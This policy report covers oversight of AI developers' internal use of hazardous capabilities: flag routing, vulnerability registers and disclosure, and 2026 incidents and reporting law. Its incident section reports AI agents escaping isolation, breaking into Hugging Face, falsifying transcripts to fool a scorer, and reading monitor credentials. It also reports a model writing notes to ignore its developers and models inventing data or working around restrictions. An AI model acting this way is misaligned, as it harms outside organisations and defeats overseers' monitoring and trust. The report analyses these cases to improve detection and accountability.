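When reviewing hazardous use, a reviewer could see the researcher's ID, such as R-114, and learn the name only if the case is escalated. Reviewers would not read the contents of an unflagged session unless it came up in a random sample. Sensitive subjects are harder to handle, because exempting all health questions from review would also exempt many questions about pathogens. It would be better to limit the exemption to ordinary models with their safeguards on, and to tell staff not to use a helpful-only model for anything private.

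In Anthropic's misuse system for business customers, the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts, while Anthropic receives details such as the category of harm and the status of the case. An AI developer could give an outside assessor the same details about cases involving its own staff. The assessor would not read anyone's prompts but would notice if a serious case had stayed open for two months.

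### Who reviews executives and the security team

The system should route a flag according to whose session was flagged. A flag on a member of the security team could go to internal audit. A flag on an executive should go to a board committee or an outside body, as an executive's request for approval would. Neither the executive nor the ordinary reviewers should be able to see or close the case.

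A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board might be able to review the flagged sessions of OpenAI's chief executive. It already oversees the company's judgements about whether its protections are adequate for a model. Reviewing sessions would be a different job, and the committee would need its own access to the log. Otherwise it would see only what management chose to send.

Executives can fairly object that their sessions contain legal advice and plans for deals. The outside reviewer could open a session's contents only if the session involved a hazardous capability or the monitor raised a serious flag. A lawyer from outside the company could remove privileged material before the reviewer reads them.

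This routing fails if the monitors never read the executive's sessions. Exemptions happen even when nobody intends harm. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which the company neither logged nor monitored an employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the company found out because one of the agents that the first agent launched deleted a large number of jobs. The outside reviewer should also receive a current list of everyone whose sessions the monitors skip.

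## Handling the vulnerabilities and other dangerous results that models produce

A researcher can follow every rule and still produce a working attack on an open-source library. Even if two people approved the job, the company's software logged it, and a reviewer found nothing wrong, the company could now hold a way to break into thousands of products. The attack would keep working until the library's maintainers fixed the flaw. A usage log can't deal with this danger because it records what happened in a session, and the danger is now in the result.

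### A register of results

For this the company needs a second record, a register with one entry for each dangerous result. Unlike a log entry, a register entry changes as people learn of the result and someone fixes it. The library attack might have this one:

| Field | Entry for item X-88 |
|---|---|
| Found | 14 October, in log entry 4,182,007 |
| What it is | Flaw in version 4.2 of the library, with working attack code |
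| Who knows | Researcher R-114, the security lead, two outside testers, the maintainers |
| Who was told, and when | The maintainers, 19 October |
| Deadline for publication | 17 January |
| Fixed? | Patch released 12 November; many users have not installed it |
| Person responsible | The security lead |

If criminals use the flaw against a hospital the following April, investigators can start with the people who knew about it. They can also see that the patch came out five months before the break-in. Criminals often work out an attack by studying a patch, so the break-in wouldn't show that anyone at the company leaked the code.

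An outside assessor can check the register against the log, since every logged session that produced an attack should have an entry. An entry with no recent changes may mean nobody is working on the problem.

### Coordinated disclosure

The software industry usually handles vulnerabilities through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to fix the flaw and then makes the flaw public. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out how the company does this.

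A person first checks that the flaw is real, since models can report flaws that don't exist. Anthropic then sends the maintainers a report, labelled as an AI discovery, with a suggested fix if it has one. Before sending many reports to one project, it tries to agree on a pace with the maintainers. If they don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to report the flaw to an outside coordinator.

Starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. The deadline for earlier reports is 90 days. Maintainers who are making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days, which can be extended by another seven. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details,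 so that users have time to install it.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* leaves the timing of disclosure open by default, partly because the company expects its models to find more complex bugs that take longer to fix. OpenAI reserves the right to publish if that would serve the public interest.

Publishing a vulnerability risks helping attackers. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that attackers exploited one flaw found by an AI agent within four days of its disclosure. Google's researchers saw attackers use only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, but AI makes such attacks easier to build. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the model turning public information about fixed flaws into working attacks, one of which took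 less than a day and cost under $2,000.

Even so, a deadline is the better default for oversight. Without one, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is waiting for a difficult fix or withholding a flaw without good reason.

### What happened to the flaws Mythos found

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected companies access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. At first the partners' findings stayed inside the programme. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, new rules then let partners share their findings with others, including open-source maintainers and the public.

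Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
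| Patched | 629 |

Not every report went through all the stages, because 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside review. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

The number of flaws Anthropic holds and hasn't reported is more worrying. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out through that route. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it has not had the capacity to report. It has therefore unintentionally built up a stockpile that would be valuable to a thief. A developer could set a limit on unreported flaws and slow its search when it reaches the limit, but attackers with a similar model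 may then find the remaining flaws first.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's claims with the entries it had published. He found that Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard, while its detailed list showed 202. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with only 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck had counted ten findings that were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline.

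Anthropic has since corrected some of its numbers. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that the May figures lacked detail and called it "a big problem" that the company was in effect asking people to trust it. The detailed list partly addresses his complaint, since it gave Garrity something to check.

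### Committing to a finding without revealing it

Anthropic can't describe an unpatched flaw in public without helping attackers, so it publishes a hash of the description instead. If $d$ is the document describing the flaw and $H$ is the hash function, the company publishes

$$c = H(d)$$

and keeps $d$ secret. When it later releases $d$, anyone can compute the hash and compare it with $c$.

Nobody can work backwards from the hash $c$ to the document, and the document is too detailed to guess because it includes the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the attack code. Anthropic also can't publish $c$ now and later produce a more impressive finding that matches it, just as an administrator can't edit a log entry without changing its hash.

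The public ledger had 7,349 of these commitments on 2 November. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainers, an entry shows only the hash and a date. It also shows the severity once Anthropic has sent the report, and the project's name once the disclosure period ends.

A matching hash proves that Anthropic had that exact document by the time the hash appeared in public. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the file could even be empty. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash, so an outsider who wants to prove the date needs a saved copy of the ledger.

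Like the log of use, the ledger can be incomplete, because someone who wants to save a flaw for an attack can leave it out. Anthropic never removes a hash, but if it withdraws a commitment before revealing the finding, the public sees only the hash, the date and a mark showing the withdrawal. An assessor bound by confidentiality could ask to read a random sample of the unrevealed documents, including withdrawn ones, and check whether each describes a real flaw.

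### The lattice results of November 2026

An attack on encryption is harder to handle than a software flaw because there may be no single maintainer who can fix it. Anthropic dealt with an easier case in the summer, when Mythos Preview helped its researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made the attack public on 28 July. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew the proposal 17 hours after publication. No live product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

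On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, with results from an internal Claude model. Much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, relies on lattices, and this encryption is already in wide use. One paper describes a quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind two American standards, ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption.

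Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and the US government received drafts before publication. Some of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent experts. The group published its assessment the same day as the papers.

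CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. The lattices in question consist of $k$ components of size $n$, and the attack takes roughly

$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

steps, where $\text{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in $k$. If $k$ stays fixed and $n$ grows, this is a great improvement on earlier attacks. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and increase $k$ to get more security. Even against their weakest versions, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, which is much worse than older attacks that are themselves impractical.

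CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining encryption methods that rely on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to share which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they spent on each. A register should therefore include serious attacks that failed, so that users know which encryption to trust.

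On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their transition. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* adds that the agency will set a faster timetable for retiring older methods.

Experts thus had two weeks to check the results, but the results did not stay secret. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours spread throughout that time, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, an older method still in wide use. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a copy of the results, reassured people that major cryptocurrencies were safe. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asks why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me". The company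 could have prepared a short statement saying which systems were unaffected, to release if the news leaked. That would have calmed people without revealing the method.

In the same week, on 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed a separate set of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The details remain secret. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that this was not Anthropic's lattice research. Its technology chief said the centre had learned of the discovery through classified channels but wouldn't name the algorithms, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

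It may be right to keep the method for breaking encryption secret, since replacing encryption takes years and spies already store encrypted messages to read later. But the public can't tell how many people at the companies know the method or what the governments will do with it. Someone cleared to see the details should be able to read the companies' registers and answer both questions.

### How the US government decides

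Intelligence agencies have long had to choose between reporting a flaw and keeping it to spy with. The United States makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter the White House published in 2017. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), the process's review board has ten member organisations: the budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat.

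An agency that finds a flaw recommends disclosing or restricting it. Other agencies with a stake in the decision have five business days to state their position (law firm Wiley, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*). If the agencies can't agree, they have seven business days for talks before the dispute goes to the board, which can vote (WordDisk, *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*). If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the software's maker within seven business days where possible (EPIC, *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws*, 2017).

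The agencies consider how widespread the software is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence and operations, as well as commercial and diplomatic effects. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* mentions options between telling the maker everything and telling it nothing, such as releasing advice on protection without the details of the flaw, or limiting which agencies may use it. The Washington Times (2017) reported that if the board decides to withhold a flaw, it must reconsider that decision after a year.

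The charter requires an annual report with an unclassified summary. A statute reproduced on Congress.wiki also requires the Director of National Intelligence to report to the congressional intelligence committees at least once a year.

Critics have long found the process too secretive. New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) made this criticism even while welcoming the charter. The NSA administers the process but has an interest in keeping flaws for its own use. Software makers and users have no seat on the board, and agencies can ask for exceptions. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argues that AI will find so many flaws that the government has to change how it retains them for offensive operations (Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*).

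AI developers could copy the time limits, the annual review of anything withheld and the inclusion of people whose job is to protect users. They shouldn't copy the option of keeping a flaw to use in attacks, since a private company has no legitimate need for that option.

In 2026 the US government also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that it checks reports, removes duplicates and passes flaws to software makers. Participation is voluntary. Experts quoted in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Department of War (formerly Defense), which also runs offensive cyber operations, is one of the departments managing the programme. A developer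 should therefore ask for written limits on what the government may do with an unpatched flaw, and also report the flaw directly to the software's maintainers.

### Why defensive work needs several watchers

The researcher could find two flaws in the library, report one and keep the other to sell. The session would look normal because its approved purpose was to find flaws, and nobody would expect a second report. An AI agent with its own goals could also keep a flaw secret by leaving it out of its summary.

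An honest researcher and a dishonest one act the same way until the dishonest one fails to report a flaw, so someone else has to know what the session found. Software should copy possible flaws into the register as the agent finds them, before the researcher writes a report. A reviewer from another team can then compare the register with the reports sent out, and the maintainers can confirm what they received.

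A separate team could also search a sample of the same code again, preferably with a different model. This has a fair chance of working because independent searches often find the same flaws, as Anthropic's many duplicates and the 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched suggest. If the second search finds a flaw that the researcher didn't report, that wouldn't prove theft, since the first search may have missed it. But a researcher whose searches repeatedly miss serious flaws deserves a closer look.

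To limit leaks, most of these watchers should learn only that a flaw exists, who has it and whether the maintainers have been notified. The second search team can work from the library itself without seeing the attack code.

### Biological results

A model might also produce a design that would make a pathogen more dangerous. Coordinated disclosure is a poor fit for this case because no maintainer could release a patch. Publishing the design after 30 or 90 days would help anyone who wanted to use it, without pressuring anyone to fix the problem. The default should be never to publish the design.

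The company should stop the work, restrict the result to as few people as possible and contact a government biosecurity official it has chosen in advance. The official can decide whether vaccine researchers need to know, and whether companies that make DNA to order should screen for certain sequences. The researchers and companies may need only a warning or a list of sequences, without the full design.

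The register entry should be vague too. "Possible way to increase transmission, reported to the biosecurity official on 3 March" is enough for most readers, but naming the pathogen and the change could give away the idea. If the company commits to the result with a hash, it should add a random number before hashing, as with any short content, and give the hash only to the official.

A company can mark a software vulnerability as fixed once the library is patched, but it can't do the same for a dangerous design. The log entry should stay open even after the company deletes the design, because the people who saw it may remember how it works.

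## What records revealed and missed in the incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had detailed records of what the agents did. Its staff had investigated some of this activity before the break-in, and then let the tests continue.

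### The test and its missing safeguards

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must build a working attack on it. OpenAI switched off the filters that block such work for customers so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that the company uses in its products.

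METR estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release it. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, so a rule covering only unreleased models would not have applied to them.

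Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own runs. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. When agents couldn't solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, which led them out of their isolated environment. Checking beforehand that each task is possible, as Anthropic now recommends, would have removed much of the motive to cheat.

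### Warnings before the break-in

Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board on an internal server and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the agents using a message board there too. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

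The server crashed on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and notified the maker of its software. The tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July (all times here are UTC).

The security tool worked in June, and a person reviewed its alert under OpenAI's normal procedure but misinterpreted it. Staff had seen agents use a message board in May and again in June, yet OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or grasp its significance. Someone rereading the closed June case alongside the May report might have noticed the pattern.

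Many test jobs used the same credentials for the server, which made the records harder to use because no one could tell from the login alone which agent had done what.

### How OpenAI found out

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into a user's account at another, unnamed service.

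Hugging Face noticed the attack first and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's defenders had tried to use a leading American lab's model, but its cyber safeguards hindered them, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

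OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned its research network, which other agents were attacking by then. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used any of these to interfere with monitoring. But agents with such credentials may be able to tamper with the evidence, which is a strong reason to keep a copy of the log somewhere they can't reach.

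On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies could now connect their cases, and OpenAI told the public about the break-in on 21 July. Fortune (2026) pointed out in August that OpenAI had learned of the break-in about a week after it ended. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

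### What METR could reconstruct

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

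The agents' reasoning helped METR work out why they broke in. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. It would be hard to choose between these explanations from a list of commands alone, because the same break-in could serve either purpose.

The first set of transcripts OpenAI gave METR was much too small. It contained about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that transcripts were missing, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board and supplied another 1,196, some of them duplicates. METR checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the session that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant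 messages. Other outside assessors could use the same check whenever a company chooses the records they see.

The transcripts also had gaps. They included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not recover quickly enough. METR estimated the missing times and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Resets of the agents' machines had erased small parts of many transcripts. METR had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

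At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries, which showed the agent running one command when it had run another. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and wanted to fake a legitimate solution. All the false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those systems read a different record from the one METR received. The false entries also show a limit of recording everything at the servers that run the model. Those servers would record the false result, because that is what the model received. To detect the deception, the company also needs a record from the machine that ran the command.

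METR couldn't read all this material itself, so it had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. METR found that its AI analysts often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and in one case they failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the analysts lied, but it wasn't confident it would have noticed.

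The terms of the investigation also limited what it could reveal. OpenAI chose the dates and could redact anything not already public, although METR said it mentioned every important redaction. They agreed that the investigation would not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. METR explained the agents' behaviour in great detail but therefore did not examine why staff let the tests continue in June.

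### The replay and the September escape

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system described in its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) to see what its misalignment monitors would have caught had they been on. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face.

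OpenAI believes that this would have given its staff time to stop the agents before they could reach outside services. But the company's own timeline shows agents reaching an outside website just after midnight on 8 July. An alert 30 minutes later would have come about 76 hours before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI seems to have counted from a later escape. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

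The September case is better evidence because the monitors were running live. During training, a model used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged the connection within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way.

After this escape, OpenAI paused this type of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation, whereas in June people had not treated an escape as a reason to stop. According to The Tribune, the pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences, as it explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

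An unexpected internet connection is fairly easy to recognise, but some of the six other cases OpenAI disclosed in September were harder to spot. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to its own working notes, including one to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such notes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* dates the incident to 18 July and its discovery to 9 August.

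In another case, a model looking for revenue data used an access key that someone had left exposed online. It failed to get the figures, invented some and claimed they came from the website it had been asked to use. OpenAI discovered this after ten days. Both cases happened before OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, so they don't show how quickly the current system would find something similar.

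### Cases at other companies

Outside testers sometimes noticed a problem before the developer did. On 29 July the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about an exercise in which OpenAI's models had reached the real internet because of a set-up error. The exercise's invented target happened to have the same name as a real web domain. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident also credited the UK's AI Security Institute with identifying and investigating another case.

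Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during cyber tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* counts three of them. The tests ran without cyber safeguards, and a set-up error had connected them to the internet, as in the Irregular exercise. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

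Anthropic's monitors sampled so little of this traffic that they were unlikely to catch the incidents as they happened, which made its later search of stored transcripts more important. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

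On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Usually Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

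In one of these actions, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

Filling in a web form requires no dangerous capability, so a company that reviewed only sessions involving cyberattacks or biology could easily miss a case like this, even if it had kept a complete transcript. It would make sense to flag anything an agent submits to an outside website during a test, whatever the model's abilities.

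Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### The engineer's searches

In October the authorities charged an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing describes searches the engineer allegedly made with an internal AI tool. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* reports that OpenAI saw no sign of access to model weights.

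If the allegation is true, records of AI use have helped investigators reconstruct what an employee did. But investigators could have looked up the employee's searches after something else made them suspicious, so this wouldn't show that monitoring the tool exposed the plan. A log limited to hazardous capabilities might not include such searches, because searching is an ordinary use of AI.

The case also gives employees a reason to want a tamper-evident log. When a company accuses an employee, its evidence may come from a system it controls. If an outside body already holds the log's root hash, the defence can check whether anyone has changed or deleted an entry since the hash was taken.

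### Detection times

| Case | Time to detection | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' internet access before the Hugging Face break-in | 11½ days, from first contact on 8 July to the alert on 19 July | Impossible tasks and weak isolation |
| OpenAI's role in the break-in | About 9 days, from first access on 11 July | Same |
| The same activity in OpenAI's replay | About 30 minutes after the escape | Same |
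| September escape during training | 15 minutes, plus 3 until human review | Configuration error |
| Model's notes telling it to ignore developers | 22 days | Unclear |
| Unauthorised use of an exposed access key | 10 days | Agent could not get the data it needed |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | About two months, including the time to report it | Agent had access to a live website |

These times probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table can't include incidents that nobody has found yet, and the hardest ones to find are the most likely to be missing. The companies also chose which cases to describe. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* repeats OpenAI's caution that its six cases don't measure how often such behaviour occurs. The companies also can't be ranked by their number of disclosures,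 because one that searches its records carefully will find more to disclose.

The 30 minutes in the replay are not comparable with the 15 minutes in September. OpenAI's engineers already knew the recording contained an attack and had spent weeks studying it. On a normal day, the same alert would arrive among false alarms from thousands of other sessions. The replay also left out the on-call responder, who would have had to decide whether to immediately stop an important test without knowing how it would end.

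## What the law requires developers to report

OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in two days after its own alert. It is unclear whether any law required OpenAI to tell anyone. California's SB 53 was already in force, but the break-in may not have met the law's definition of a reportable incident.

New York and Illinois have since passed close copies of SB 53, and the European Union has its own rules. All four sets of rules address internal use in some way. They require developers to assess risks and report incidents, but none requires developers to log, or even count, each use of a hazardous capability.

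### California's SB 53

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

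A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from its own use of its models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
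- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out an important kind of insider misuse, which is hacking directed by a human. An employee's use of a helpful-only model to design a pathogen would fall under the first item. But if the employee directed the same model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the second item would not apply, because a human would be supervising the attack. The developer could therefore leave such attacks out of its assessments and still follow the law.

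Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule without the office's approval by informing it in writing. A developer that made no assessment in that period would have nothing to summarise, but it must still follow its own framework, which has to describe how it assesses these risks.

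California exempts the summaries from its public records law, and only officials who need the information may read them. Developers must publish the framework and a report on each new model they make available to others, but they don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026.

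### Which incidents count

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Most of the definition requires harm that has already happened. It covers death or injury caused by tampering with model weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A near miss counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

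The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would have to qualify as a near miss. Some agents falsified their transcripts to fool the test's scorer, and the test was about hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. The four incidents Anthropic disclosed between July and September fit even less well, because the company found no attempt by its models to hide anything.

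California needs a broader definition if it wants developers to report cases like these. The definition could, for example, cover any unauthorised entry by a model into someone else's computers, whether or not the model deceived anyone.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and definition of an incident as California's law, and it requires the same confidential summaries every three months. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

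New York is stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. They need approval from a new office in the Department of Financial Services to file their summaries on a different schedule. Large developers must register with that office every two years and pay for its work. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

The office may also consider additional reporting requirements when it writes its rules. That might let it ask developers, without a new law, how often they use helpful-only models for hazardous work.

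Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which also requires the summaries and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

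The main addition is a yearly audit from 2028. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit has to check compliance with the section of the law that requires companies to file internal-use summaries and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore compare a summary with the company's records, which nobody has to do in California or New York. A different section requires companies to report incidents, so the auditor might not check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

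### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the leading companies have signed, though Meta refused.

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

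These duties apply once a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers most internal use, although the phrase suggests otherwise. They rely on a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts some purely internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This supports their reading for the models relevant to this report. A company could contest that reading, because recitals only guide how courts interpret the binding articles.

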